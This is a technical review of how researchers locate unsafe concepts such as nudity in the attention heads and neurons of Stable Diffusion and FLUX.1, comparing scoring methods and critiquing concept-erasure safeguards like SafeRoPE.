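# Locating unsafe concepts in the attention heads and neurons of image diffusion models

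## How a prompt shapes an image, and which parts of the model can be examined

Text-to-image diffusion models are neural networks that turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Researchers know the internals of two families, Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1, especially well because the developers released the weights of several versions. These models can produce sexual and violent pictures, or close imitations of an artist's style. In *ConceptPrune*, Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024) trace this risk to training sets of billions of images that developers scraped from the web, often with little human checking.

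One remedy is concept erasure, which changes a model, or its behaviour while generating, so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. A concept here is any nameable kind of visual content, such as nudity, blood, a dog or Van Gogh's style. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, observe that most erasure methods intervene at a place fixed in advance, without first identifying which parts of the model are related to the concept. Other researchers first search for the attention heads (units that carry information between words and picture) or the neurons that produce a concept. The harder problem is then to determine whether those parts carry the unsafe meaning or only respond to a certain word or style of prompt.

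### From noise to picture

A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in small steps. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, introduced the design behind Stable Diffusion. An autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress a picture and restore it, first reduces the image to a much smaller grid of numbers called the latent, and all the denoising happens in that grid. For training, developers take the latent z₀ of a real picture and mix in random noise ε. In the notation of Li and colleagues the mixture at time t is

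zₜ = αₜ z₀ + σₜ ε

where αₜ and σₜ set the proportions of picture and noise. The network receives zₜ, the time and the encoded prompt, and training pushes it to predict ε. FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 follow a variant called rectified flow. There αₜ equals 1 − σₜ, which puts picture and noise at the two ends of a straight line, and the network predicts the direction of travel along that line.

To make a new picture, the program samples a latent of pure noise, then repeatedly runs the network and uses its prediction to remove a little of the noise. The decoder half of the autoencoder turns the last latent into an image. Park, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, used 50 such steps with Stable Diffusion 1.4, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Concepts Lie Within?*, used 28 with FLUX.1-dev. Each head produces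 new numbers at every step, so anyone who wants one number per head has to average over the steps or choose among them. The steps are not interchangeable, since Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, saw that the early ones already settle the layout of the picture. They also note that two random seeds give drastically different pictures for the same prompt, so a before-and-after comparison has to start both runs from the same noise.

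The prompt enters through a text encoder, which splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each a vector. Stable Diffusion 1.x uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. This encoder accepts up to 77 tokens. FLUX.1 uses two encoders. T5, a language model trained only on text, supplies one vector per token, and CLIP supplies a single vector for the whole prompt. *NanoFLUX* (2026) gives their sizes as 5 billion and 120 million parameters, respectively. In both Stable Diffusion 1.x and FLUX.1, the vector for a word also depends on the words around it, so an attention head that responds to the token "hat" is responding to "hat" as used in that prompt.

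### Cross-attention in the U-Net

The denoising network of Stable Diffusion 1.x is a U-Net, a largely convolutional network that shrinks the latent grid in stages and then enlarges it again. Transformer blocks sit between the convolutions. Each block has a self-attention layer, where image positions exchange information; a cross-attention layer, which brings in information from the text; and a feed-forward layer. The attention layers treat each grid position as one image token.

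An attention layer runs several heads in parallel. Each head has its own learned projections, which produce a query vector for every image token (the rows of a matrix Q) and a key and a value vector for every text token (the rows of K and V). It then computes

M = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), output = MV

where d is the length of a query or key vector. The product QKᵀ scores every image token against every text token. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each by the total of its row, so that every row sums to one. A further linear layer combines the outputs of the heads. Stable Diffusion 1.x has 128 cross-attention heads in all.

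Take the prompt "dog wearing hat", and one image token in the region where the hat will appear. If its scores against the three words are 0, 1 and 2, the exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, and division by their sum gives weights of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. With two more image tokens, and figures that are likewise invented, a corner of the head's map M might look like this:

| Image token | "dog" | "wearing" | "hat" |
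|---|---|---|---|
| on the hat | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| on the muzzle | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| on the lawn | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

A row gives the weights for one image token: the token on the hat receives 0.67 of the value vector of "hat", 0.24 of that of "wearing" and 0.09 of that of "dog". A column, laid out on the image grid, is a heat map of one word. (A real map in Stable Diffusion 1.x has 77 columns, because the start and end markers and the padding also receive weight.) *What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) made such heat maps for "monkey", "hat" and "walking" from one short prompt by summing over all heads, layers and steps. That sum shows where a word acts but not which head is responsible, so studies of single heads keep the maps separate and usually reduce each column to one score.

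The map M also leaves out the content that moves into the image, which is in V. M contains only proportions, so a head may put heavy weight on "hat" and still pass on a vector that makes little difference to the picture.

### Joint attention in the diffusion transformer

Newer models replace the U-Net with a transformer. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) describes the one designed for Stable Diffusion 3, which places text tokens and image tokens in one sequence. The model uses separate weights for each kind of token, but its attention operation passes information between them in both directions. According to *TIDE* (2026), most leading image models, including FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image, now use this architecture.

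FLUX.1's developers published no technical description of it. *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (Greenberg, 2025) reconstructs the design from the source code. The model has 19 "double-stream" blocks, which use separate weights for text and image, followed by "single-stream" blocks, which use one set of weights for both. Zhang and colleagues count 38 single-stream blocks in FLUX.1-dev, which makes 57 blocks in total. Each block has 24 heads, so the model has 1,368 heads, more than ten times the number of cross-attention heads in Stable Diffusion 1.x.

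In every one of these heads all tokens supply queries, keys and values. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels there are 512 text positions and 1,024 image tokens, and the attention matrix has 1,536 rows and as many columns. It falls into four blocks:

| | 512 text columns | 1,024 image columns |
|---|---|---|
| 512 text rows | text to text | text to image |
| 1,024 image rows | image to text | image to image |

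The small map for "dog wearing hat" is in the lower left block. Its "hat" column now has 1,024 numbers, one for each image token. Zhang and colleagues treat this block as the equivalent of the U-Net's cross-attention map, and most work on heads in FLUX.1 depends on that interpretation.

The equivalence is only approximate. The softmax runs over the whole row, so an image token divides its weight among 1,536 tokens, most of them image tokens. A low value under "hat" may only mean that the token attended strongly to neighbouring image tokens. The text vectors also change. A U-Net feeds the same text vectors into every layer, but *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025) explains that in a joint-attention model they change from block to block. By the thirtieth block, the vector in the position of "hat" also contains information from other words and from the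 image. *HeadRouter* (2024) accordingly describes the influence of words in such models as less explicit.

FLUX.1 also uses the prompt in a second way, by combining a single CLIP vector for the whole prompt with the time to scale and shift activations inside the blocks. Attention maps don't record this influence. Esser and colleagues note that a pooled vector of this kind keeps only coarse information about the text, but "a nude figure" is fairly coarse, so a search confined to attention maps could miss concepts that reach the image this way.

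### Feed-forward layers and the word "neuron"

Attention moves information between tokens. The feed-forward layer then transforms each token on its own. Chavhan and colleagues write the layer in Stable Diffusion as

h = g(W₁z), output = W₂h

where z is the token's vector, W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices and g is a nonlinear function. The intermediate vector h is usually wider than z. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 such layers.

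A neuron usually means one coordinate of a layer's activation, such as the seventh entry of h. *NEAT* (2025), a study of language models, uses the word this way and switches off a neuron by setting the matching column of the second weight matrix to zero. Chavhan and colleagues score single entries of W₂ and call them "weight neurons", which they distinguish from neurons in the usual sense. *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs* (2026) calls parameters in the projection matrices of cross-attention "concept neurons". Li and colleagues call an entire linear module a "Unit Neuron".

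The number of neurons depends on how a neuron is defined. In the design of Esser and colleagues, a model with 24 blocks has 1,536 features per token and widens them to 6,144 inside the feed-forward layer. The second matrix of one such layer contains 6,144 neurons if a neuron is a coordinate, about 9.4 million if it is a weight, and one if it is a module. A claim that a tiny share of neurons controls a concept therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition the researchers used.

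### Four claims about a component

Suppose a researcher finds a head in which image tokens put heavy weight on the word "hat", and calls it the hat head. That label can stand for four different claims, which papers often fail to keep separate.

The weakest evidence is response, where the head's values rise when the prompt mentions a hat. They might rise as much for "scarf", "teapot" or whatever noun ends the sentence. *Continual Personalization for Diffusion Models* (2025) ran into this problem with neurons in cross-attention layers. Selecting neurons under different prompts produced heavily overlapping sets, which suggested that many of the chosen neurons serve image generation in general. The method therefore uses a varied set of prompts to find these general neurons and separate them from the concept's neurons.

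Discrimination is a stricter standard. The head's response must differ between hats and other things reliably enough that someone could tell from the numbers alone which of them the prompt contained. Even then, the image may not depend on this head. If other heads carry the same information, the dog will still be wearing a hat in the image after the researcher switches this one off.

The hat depends on a component if it fails to appear without that component. Testing this requires ablation, which means removing or weakening the component and looking at the new picture. However, switching off every head in the network would remove the dog as well as the hat. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SafeRoPE*, saw a milder version of this in FLUX.1, where disturbing all heads indiscriminately degraded image quality.

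The alteration must also be specific, removing the hat but leaving the dog, the lawn and other people's scarves unchanged. Altering neurons may not be specific enough because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) attributes the loss of image quality that often accompanies neuron-level erasure to polysemantic neurons. That is plausible, though the loss could equally come from a crude intervention on well-chosen neurons. Specificity alone is not enough, because removing an idle attention head would leave the whole image unchanged, including the hat.

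When Tang and colleagues kept a scene's layout fixed in Stable Diffusion and changed only an adjective in the prompt, the whole image changed along with the noun the adjective described. If changing one word has such wide effects, altering an attention head will probably also affect more than the target concept, and its side effects are best compared with those of other interventions of similar strength. Park and colleagues also warn that the heads least relevant to one concept may matter a good deal to another.

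### When a picture counts as unsafe

"Unsafe" has no fixed boundary, so it is harder to recognise than an object such as a hat. Zhang and colleagues define risky content as whatever the model's deployer defines as risky in its policy. A publisher of anatomy textbooks and a maker of children's games would define it differently. Researchers measure the content a policy covers by using a set of prompts that tend to elicit it and a detector that checks the resulting images.

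The best-known public prompt set is I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), which a group at the Technical University of Darmstadt and its partners released with *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022). It covers hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Papers that report results on I2P may use different parts of it. Zhang and colleagues use 931 of its prompts to test for sexual content, while *PromptGuard* (2025) excludes the sexual prompts because of their low quality and reclassifies others that were mislabeled.

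A detector is a separate image classifier. NudeNet, the usual choice for nudity, labels body parts and gives each detection a confidence value. Zhang and colleagues accept detections with a confidence of at least 0.7. NudeNet's classes include bellies, feet and armpits, so the count depends on which classes the researcher regards as unsafe. Other detectors cover more than nudity; the one in *PromptGuard* assigns each picture to a safe category or to one of several unsafe ones. Zhang and colleagues use the detections to compute a risk rate, which is the number of flagged pictures after an intervention divided by the number before it. If the original model produces 80 flagged pictures and the altered model produces 20 from the same prompts, the risk rate is 25 percent.

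Testing specificity also requires harmless prompts. Zhang and colleagues use 1,000 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and three measures. The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt, LPIPS measures the perceived difference between the pictures before and after the change, and FID compares the two sets of pictures as a whole. Li and colleagues also distinguish concepts unrelated to the target from concepts close to it in meaning or appearance, a distinction that such captions can blur. Removing nudity from a model is more likely to damage its pictures of swimmers, statues and ordinary portraits than its pictures of street scenes and kitchens.

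## Attention maps: which heads respond to a concept word

Ranking a model's attention heads by their response to a concept requires reducing each head's maps to a single number. Park and colleagues devised such a score for the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.4, and Zhang and colleagues devised another for FLUX.1-dev. The scores use attention in quite different ways, so a high value in one does not mean the same as in the other.

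### The head relevance vector

Park and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4o for 34 common concepts, such as Animals, Material and Weather Conditions, and for ten words to represent each. The words for Animals include "dog", "butterfly" and "cow". The researchers then generated 2,100 pictures. For 1,000 of them, they put the class names of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into the prompt template "A photo of a ...". They took the prompts for the other 1,100 from PromptHero, a website for sharing prompts.

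While the model generates a picture, a program carries out the same procedure for each of the 128 cross-attention heads at each of the 50 steps:

1. Draw one word at random for each concept, which gives 34 words.
2. Encode each word on its own, pass it through the head's key projection, and discard the start marker, end marker and padding.
3. Compute attention between the head's image queries and these keys, with the softmax running over the 34 words only.
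4. Average the weights over all image positions, which leaves one number per concept.
5. Give one vote to the concept with the largest number.

The sampled words are not part of the prompt and don't affect the picture, so a head can collect votes for Animals while the model is drawing a teapot. The result for each concept is a head relevance vector (HRV), which has one number per head. HRVs show which concepts a head's queries tend to match across a wide range of pictures, not how the head responds when a prompt mentions an animal.

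An invented model with three heads and three concepts shows the arithmetic. Suppose the program has drawn the words "dog", "red" and "wood", and the latent has only two positions. In head A the softmax gives weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at one position and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 at the other. The averages are 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15, so Animals gets the vote. After ten rounds the count might look like this:

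| Concept | Head A | Head B | Head C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 7 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Color | 2 | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| Material | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 |

The last step rescales each row so that it adds up to the number of heads, which is three here and 128 in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The HRV becomes (2.1, 0.6, 0.3) for Animals, (0.5, 1.75, 0.75) for Color and (0.375, 0.375, 2.25) for Material. An entry of 1 is average. The rescaling hides how many votes a concept received in total, so a concept with very few votes still gets a "most relevant" head, based on very little evidence.

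Park and colleagues count votes rather than simply adding up the averaged attention weights, because heads work on different scales. They measured the average size of each head's scores before the softmax and found that it ranged from 0.51 to 4.11, a factor of about eight. The softmax exaggerates such differences. If a small-scale head scores three words 0.5, 0.25 and 0, the weights are 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25. A head with the same preferences on a scale eight times larger scores them 4, 2 and 0, and its weights are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. In a plain sum, the large-scale head would add about twice as much to the leading concept as the small-scale one, whereas with voting each head adds one.

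The drawback of voting is that it ignores the margin. In any single round, a head that responds slightly more to one concept than to the next counts as much as a head that responds far more. Over 105,000 rounds per head, a slight difference should produce a more even split of votes, so losing the margin is probably tolerable.

Pooling the votes from all 50 steps also seems to do little harm. Park and colleagues computed a separate vector for each concept at each step, and the resulting 1,700 vectors clustered by concept, almost regardless of step.

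### The choice of concepts and words

None of the 34 concepts is unsafe. The list includes People (with words such as "child", "doctor" and "tourist"), Clothing, Facial Features, and Poses and Gestures, but no nudity, blood, violence or weapons. Brand Logos comes closest to protected content. Image style has general labels such as "cartoon" and "pop art" but no artists' names. The published HRVs therefore cover only ordinary content, and anyone who applies the method to unsafe content is assuming it will carry over.

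Adding a concept is fairly easy. When Park and colleagues added Tableware as a thirty-fifth concept and rebuilt all the vectors, those of the original 34 looked almost the same. But few concepts on the list are closely related to tableware. If Nudity were added, votes would be split between it and People, Clothing, and Poses and Gestures, which can change a ranking even though the model has not changed.

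Suppose, for example, that someone adds the concept Fur to the invented model above, and four of head A's seven votes for Animals go to Fur instead. The Animals row is now 3, 2 and 1, and the HRV changes from (2.1, 0.6, 0.3) to (1.5, 1.0, 0.5). Head B has risen from well below average to average, although it still has two votes for Animals.

The choice of words also matters. The method failed for Facial Expressions in Stable Diffusion XL, a larger U-Net model with 1,300 cross-attention heads. The model drew happy and sad faces correctly, but the HRV did not rank the heads usefully, since weakening the supposedly relevant heads first had much the same effect as weakening them last. Park and colleagues suspect that words such as "happy", "confused" and "disgusted" are too broad to stand for the concept. A word list for violence could easily have the same weakness, because it would have to cover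 both minor injuries and large battles.

### Attention head sensitivity and the attention head vector

Zhang and colleagues start from a word that is actually in the prompt. Let t* be the position of the concept token, for example "nude", and let Aₖ be the image-to-text block of head k's attention matrix. The sensitivity of head k is

Sₖ(t*) = (1 / |Ωₖ|) · Σ Aₖ[i, t*], summed over all i in Ωₖ

where Ωₖ contains the image tokens whose weights in column t* are in the top 5 percent. In a picture with 1,024 image tokens, these are about 51. The restriction to the top 5 percent reflects the fact that most objects fill only part of a picture, so an average over the whole picture would consist mainly of background.

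For example, if a small picture has 40 image tokens, the top 5 percent is two tokens. In one head, the column for "hat" has weights of 0.30 and 0.20 on the hat and 0.01 at each of the other 38 positions. The head's sensitivity is the mean of the top two weights, 0.25. Another head has a weight of 0.022 at every position, so its sensitivity is 0.022. The plain average over all 40 tokens is 0.022 for both heads, so it would not distinguish them.

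The attention head vector (AHV) lists the sensitivities of all heads in a fixed order:

v(t*) = (S₁(t*), S₂(t*), ..., S₁₃₆₈(t*))

with one entry for each head in FLUX.1-dev. In the small example its first two entries would be 0.25 and 0.022. Zhang and colleagues average the vectors over the denoising steps. For the reference vectors in their safeguard they use only the early and middle steps, because vectors from those steps distinguish concepts better than later ones do. They also used the same random seed for all the harmless reference prompts, so those vectors show the effect of varying the prompt template but not the effect of varying the starting noise.

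An AHV describes one token in one prompt, whereas an HRV summarises 2,100 pictures. The AHV also reflects generation more closely, because it uses the weights with which the head mixes information into the image. The softmax in the HRV procedure covers only the 34 sampled words, so all of a head's votes could go to Animals even if, in normal operation, the head gives nearly all its weight to the start marker.

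Sensitivity, however, has no safeguard against differences of scale. A head with large scores before the softmax tends to produce sharp peaks, which raise the mean of the top 5 percent whatever the word is. The eightfold range comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the range in FLUX.1 may well be smaller, but some of the variation in sensitivity could come from scale and have nothing to do with the concept.

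### A few heads hold most of the sensitivity

Zhang and colleagues took 100 object classes from a small version of ImageNet and had the language model Gemini write 15 prompt templates for each. They then ranked all 1,368 heads by their sensitivity to the object's name for the resulting 1,500 prompts. The top 5 percent, about 68 heads, accounted for 78.2 percent of the total sensitivity, so an average head in this group was almost 70 times as sensitive as an average head outside it.

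There is much less evidence for nudity. Zhang and colleagues map all heads for the word "nude" in a single prompt, averaged over the denoising steps. Most values are close to zero, as expected when attention is spread over so many tokens. The sensitive heads are scattered, mainly in blocks 6 to 27, which include most of the double-stream blocks and the first few single-stream blocks. A map from one prompt cannot show whether another sentence or a synonym would highlight the same heads.

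A high concentration also does not show that the heads specialise. The figure would still be 78.2 percent if 68 heads responded strongly to every noun and the rest responded to none. In that case "nude" and "teapot" would highlight the same heads, and it would be wrong to call them nudity heads.

To correct for heads that respond to any important word, Zhang and colleagues' safeguard subtracts a head's average sensitivity to harmless concepts from its sensitivity to the unsafe one. A head with a sensitivity of 0.25 to "nude" and an average of 0.24 for 100 ordinary objects is left with 0.01, while a head with 0.08 and an average of 0.01 is left with 0.07. This difference is much better evidence of a link with nudity than the raw value. The map that places the sensitive heads in blocks 6 to 27 shows raw values, so some of the heads in that range may not be specific to nudity.

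The AHV can still carry information about the concept even if many of its largest entries are the same for every noun, since two words may differ in the smaller ones. Zhang and colleagues find that the nearest stored vector almost always belongs to the same object class. They also report that suppressing the heads most sensitive to "nude" removes the nudity from an example picture. This tests whether the nudity depends on those heads, which the sensitivities alone can't establish.

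### What averaging over heads loses

Tang and colleagues' heat maps sum over all heads, and several later methods for FLUX.1 average over them. *HEADHUNTER* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, measures how much is lost by combining heads. The paper is about outlining objects in images, but its results bear directly on whether a single head can represent a concept.

The method encodes a photograph into FLUX.1-dev's latent space and adds noise up to the midpoint of the denoising path. It then makes a map of the target, such as "dog", for each of the 24 heads in each of the 19 double-stream blocks, 456 maps in all. It selects the head whose outline best matches a rough outline based on the average of many heads. On PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs with hand-drawn outlines, the selected head scored 81.2 in mean intersection over union (mIoU), compared with 76.9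 for the average of all 24 heads. mIoU is the area two outlines share divided by the area they cover together, averaged over object and background; 100 is a perfect match.

So averaging blurs the outline, though the loss is only about four points. More surprisingly, the best head changes from picture to picture. The head selected most often was the best one for only 2.2 percent of the photographs. That is ten times an even share among 456 heads, but far below what a fixed "object head" would reach.

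This variation makes it harder to draw up one list of heads for a concept. If different nude pictures rely on different heads, a ranking from a few calibration prompts may miss heads that matter elsewhere. But the variation may be less of a problem than this implies, because *HEADHUNTER* also finds that averaging a handful of top heads works nearly as well as using the best one. This suggests that several heads produce similar maps and small differences decide which ranks first. Some of the variation must also come from the change of target, since the photographs show many kinds of objects.

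*HEADHUNTER* also measured how much the result depends on which other concepts compete with the target. It normally produces its rough outline by comparing attention to the target word with attention to a general "background" and to words for other things in the scene, such as "grass" and "sky". When those other scene words were removed, the score fell from 81.2 to 69.3, because attention to the surroundings ended up in the target's map. The HRV procedure uses a similar softmax over competing words. Its 34 concepts provide far more competition than "background" alone, which may explain why adding Tableware changed so little.

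Even with a good list, closely related concepts are hard to separate. In a picture with a dog and a cat, the map for "dog" covered both animals and the map for "cat" was almost empty. "Nude" and "person" are at least as hard to separate, since they cover nearly the same image regions.

### Attention weights leave out the values

A more basic objection concerns the weights themselves. Bae, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, point out that studies of cross-attention, including that of Park and colleagues, mainly analyse attention maps and neglect what the heads do with the text they attend to. They write the contribution of one head to the image features as

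Δz = A · c · W_OV

where A is the attention map, c contains the text vectors, and W_OV is the product of the head's value matrix and its output matrix. Only the factor c · W_OV carries content into the image. Both the HRV and the AHV use only queries and keys, so they would stay exactly the same if someone replaced a head's value matrix with zeros in the middle of the calculation. The head would then contribute nothing.

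Bae and colleagues rank heads by the value side instead. They take a pair of prompts such as "a mountain" and "a mountain in Van Gogh style", average the text vectors of each prompt into a single vector, and calculate how far the difference between the two moves the head's output. With c₁ for the prompt that contains the concept and c₀ for the one without it, their score amounts to

ρ = ‖(c₁ − c₀) · W_OV‖

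A large ρ means that the head turns this difference in wording into a large difference in features. This approach has been used for nudity and artists' styles. ρ can be calculated without an image, because in a U-Net neither the text vectors nor W_OV depend on the image. In FLUX.1 the text vectors do depend on the image, so the calculation would need changes.

The score has the opposite blind spot, since it contains no attention weights at all. Three invented heads show how far the rankings can diverge:

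| Head | Attention weight on the word | Length of the vector passed on at full weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Q | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| R | 0.001 | 5.0 | 0.005 |

Q contributes most, although P ranks first by attention and R ranks first by values. Even the product of attention and value only approximates the effect on the picture, because other heads may add the same content or cancel it, and later layers may not use it.

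*ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence that the values matter in FLUX.1. It compares maps based on raw attention with maps based on the outputs of the attention layers, which include the values, and finds the output maps clearly sharper. *HEADHUNTER* reports an mIoU on PASCAL VOC of 54.8 for the raw maps and 76.5 for the output maps. *HEADHUNTER* itself uses the outputs of single heads, so its results do not show that raw attention weights are reliable.

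The comparison does not cleanly test the objection, though. Helbling and colleagues compute their raw maps from text queries and image keys, the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues do. An image token's output also contains values from other image tokens, which probably help sharpen the outline. Finally, a sharp outline of a dog shows that the model's features locate the dog well, but not that a particular head supplies the content "dog".

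### From a word to a meaning

A head's sensitivity is measured from a column of the attention map, and each column belongs to one token. To build their reference vector for sexual content, Zhang and colleagues took ten sexual prompts, marked the keyword in each, and averaged the keywords' AHVs. They did the same for blood, horror, weapons and drugs. The safeguard computes an AHV for every token of a new prompt and compares each one with the references, so nobody has to mark a keyword in a user's prompt. But the references still describe how the heads respond to explicit words. If a prompt suggests nudity through several words that are harmless on their own, no single column represents the concept, and the response may be split among those words' columns.

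Helbling and colleagues partly get around this. A raw attention map in a model like FLUX.1 covers only the tokens in the prompt, and adding a concept to the prompt would change the picture. They therefore feed in extra concept tokens that attend to the image and to each other, while the image and prompt tokens do not attend to them. The picture stays the same, and the researcher can make a map for "dragon" even if the prompt never mentions one. The same method, applied to the per-head outputs that *HEADHUNTER* uses, could show which heads match "nude" in a picture whose prompt avoids the word. The researcher would still have to know which word to look for.

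The same word can have both safe and unsafe meanings. "Nude", for example, is also a shade of lipstick. A head that responds equally to a nude figure and a nude lipstick is responding to the word, while one that responds only to the figure may carry something closer to the unsafe meaning. Park and colleagues ran a roughly similar experiment with harmless words. Stable Diffusion often draws the plant when a prompt clearly uses "lavender" as a colour, so they multiplied each head's map for that token by twice the head's entry in the HRV for Color minus its entry in the HRV for Plants. Over ten such prompts with ten random seeds each, human raters judged that 63.0 percent of pictures showed the wrong sense before the change and 15.9 percent after it.

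The token was the same before and after, so the HRVs must contain some information about which heads favour one sense over another. This is the best evidence from either score that heads do more than register a word. However, the researchers chose the ten prompts because the model often got them wrong, and the change affected many heads, so the result does not single out any one head. Both senses of each word also had to come from the list of 34 concepts, so none of the tests could involve an unsafe concept.

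## Features inside heads: directions that separate unsafe from safe prompts

Scores based on attention maps keep only the result of comparing queries with keys. For their safeguard, SafeRoPE, Yang and colleagues examine the query and key vectors themselves, which have 128 entries per head in FLUX.1. Two words can receive equal attention but have quite different keys, so the vectors might separate "nude" from "teapot" in a head that is equally sensitive to both.

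Yang and colleagues select heads by how well their vectors separate unsafe from safe prompts, partly because disturbing more than 1,000 heads one by one would take a great deal of computation. They examine dependence separately, by disturbing whole groups of heads.

### Prompts made from interchangeable parts

In FLUX.1, Yang and colleagues found, a phrase that names an explicit subject rarely produces an unsafe picture by itself, and the surrounding words make a large difference. They therefore built each unsafe prompt from three parts:

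- The subject is the explicit phrase. The researchers took subjects from a public collection of prompts and had GPT-4o add more. They kept those with a similarity above 0.5 to a list of explicit seed phrases, as measured by SBERT, a model that turns sentences into vectors.
- The template is one of 30 neutral sentence frames, which GPT-4o wrote to vary the composition.
- The modifier is a string of style words from earlier research on prompts that get past safeguards.

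The combinations form a prompt set called Unsafe-1K. A program runs FLUX.1 on these prompts and records each head's query and key vectors only for the subject's tokens, which yields 1,000 unsafe vectors per head.

The templates are neutral so that the unsafe meaning comes only from the subject, but some of the modifiers themselves refer to explicit or frightening content. Collecting vectors only from subject tokens does not remove the modifiers' influence, because the surrounding words also shape a subject's vectors. A direction that these vectors share may therefore partly reflect the kind of prompt rather than the subject.

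### The unsafe subspace and the risk score

The 1,000 query vectors of one head form the columns of a matrix Q with 128 rows. Singular value decomposition splits it into three factors:

Q = UΣVᵀ

The columns of U have length one and are perpendicular to each other. The first is the direction along which the vectors have the largest total squared length, and each later column is the direction with the largest total among those perpendicular to all earlier columns. Yang and colleagues keep the first r columns, written Uᵣ, and call the span of these columns the unsafe subspace. They do the same for the keys.

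The latent risk score of a vector q is the share of its squared length that lies in this subspace:

LRS(q) = ‖Uᵣᵀq‖² / ‖q‖²

In a head with three dimensions, the unsafe subspace might be the single direction u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The score is the squared projection of q onto u divided by the squared length of q. For q = (3, 2, 1), the projection is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4 and the squared length is 9 + 4 + 1 = 14, so the score is 11.56 / 14 ≈ 0.83. For q = (0, 1, 2), the projection is 0.8 and the squared length is 5, so the score is 0.64 / 5 ≈ 0.13.

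The score doesn't depend on a vector's length or sign. The vector (6, 4, 2) also gets 0.83, and so does (−3, −2, −1), even though it points the opposite way and would match the opposite keys.

Yang and colleagues do not state the rank r of their final version. They compare it with a "low" rank of 2 and a "high" rank of 10, so it is presumably between the two. A random vector in 128 dimensions would score r/128 on average, which is 0.016 for rank 2 and 0.078 for rank 10. Scores above 0.7 are far higher than this, although a head's real vectors are also far from random.

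The comparison of ranks is weak evidence of how many dimensions nudity occupies. On Unsafe-1K, NudeNet found explicit body parts in 38.8 percent of the original model's pictures. The safeguard reduced this to 34.0 percent with rank 2, 21.6 percent with rank 10 and 15.4 percent with the final rank. The rank-10 subspace contains the smaller ones, so it probably did worse than the final rank because of the safeguard's training or a change in the selected heads. A larger subspace raises the scores of safe vectors too, and this affects which heads qualify.

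### Which heads qualify

For each head, Yang and colleagues calculate the share of unsafe vectors with a risk score above 0.7 and subtract the same share for safe vectors. They keep the head if the difference is at least 0.5. Three invented heads illustrate the rule:

| Head | Unsafe vectors above 0.7 | Safe vectors above 0.7 | Difference | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.70 | yes |
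| B | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 | no |
| C | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.45 | no |

Head B has high scores for almost all unsafe vectors, but also for most safe ones. Head C has no false alarms but still fails, because a head that detects fewer than half of the unsafe vectors cannot reach 0.5. The rule therefore favours heads that respond to the whole unsafe set over heads that respond to only one part of it.

Yang and colleagues show the heads selected for nudity on a map. In the text, they don't give the number selected from the model's 1,368 heads, describing them only as "a finite set". A later check of the selected heads covers both double-stream and single-stream blocks, so the selection includes heads from both.

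### What the first direction may contain

Analysts often subtract the average vector before this kind of decomposition, but Yang and colleagues don't describe doing so. Without that step, the first direction tends to point towards whatever all the vectors have in common, which may have nothing to do with nudity.

Suppose that in some head every unsafe vector is close to (10, 2, 0) and every safe vector is close to (10, 0, 2). The large first entry could be a constant that the head adds to every text token. The first direction is almost exactly (10, 2, 0) divided by its length. Unsafe vectors score about 1.0 and safe vectors score 0.92. Since all vectors in both groups score above 0.7, the difference between the two shares is zero and the rule rejects the head.

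Comparing with safe prompts therefore prevents a head from qualifying because of a direction common to all text. But it also rejects a head whose vectors separate the two groups perfectly in their second and third entries. Subtracting the average safe vector first would reveal this difference, leaving (0, 2, −2) for the unsafe vectors and only small remainders for the safe ones. The selection may therefore miss heads where a large common component hides a small but reliable difference.

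Comparing unsafe prompts with safe ones does not filter out features that are unrelated to safety but happen to be common to the unsafe prompts and absent from the safe ones. The severity of this problem depends on which safe prompts are used.

### The safe side of the comparison

Yang and colleagues use a set of safe prompts to select heads, but they do not describe that set where they define the selection rule. They specify safe prompts only for the later training of the safeguard, which uses captions from COCO. If they also used these captions to select heads, the safe and unsafe prompts differed in much more than safety. COCO captions are plain sentences, often without a person in them, and do not end with a string of style words. A head could then be selected because it separates elaborate prompts about a woman from plain sentences about a bus.

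They also do not specify which tokens count in the safe prompts, whereas only the subject's tokens count in the unsafe ones. A short caption leaves most of the 512 text positions as padding, so if all positions counted, a head might qualify by separating content words from padding. Safe prompts that describe clothed subjects, using the same templates, modifiers and choice of tokens, would remove most of these differences.

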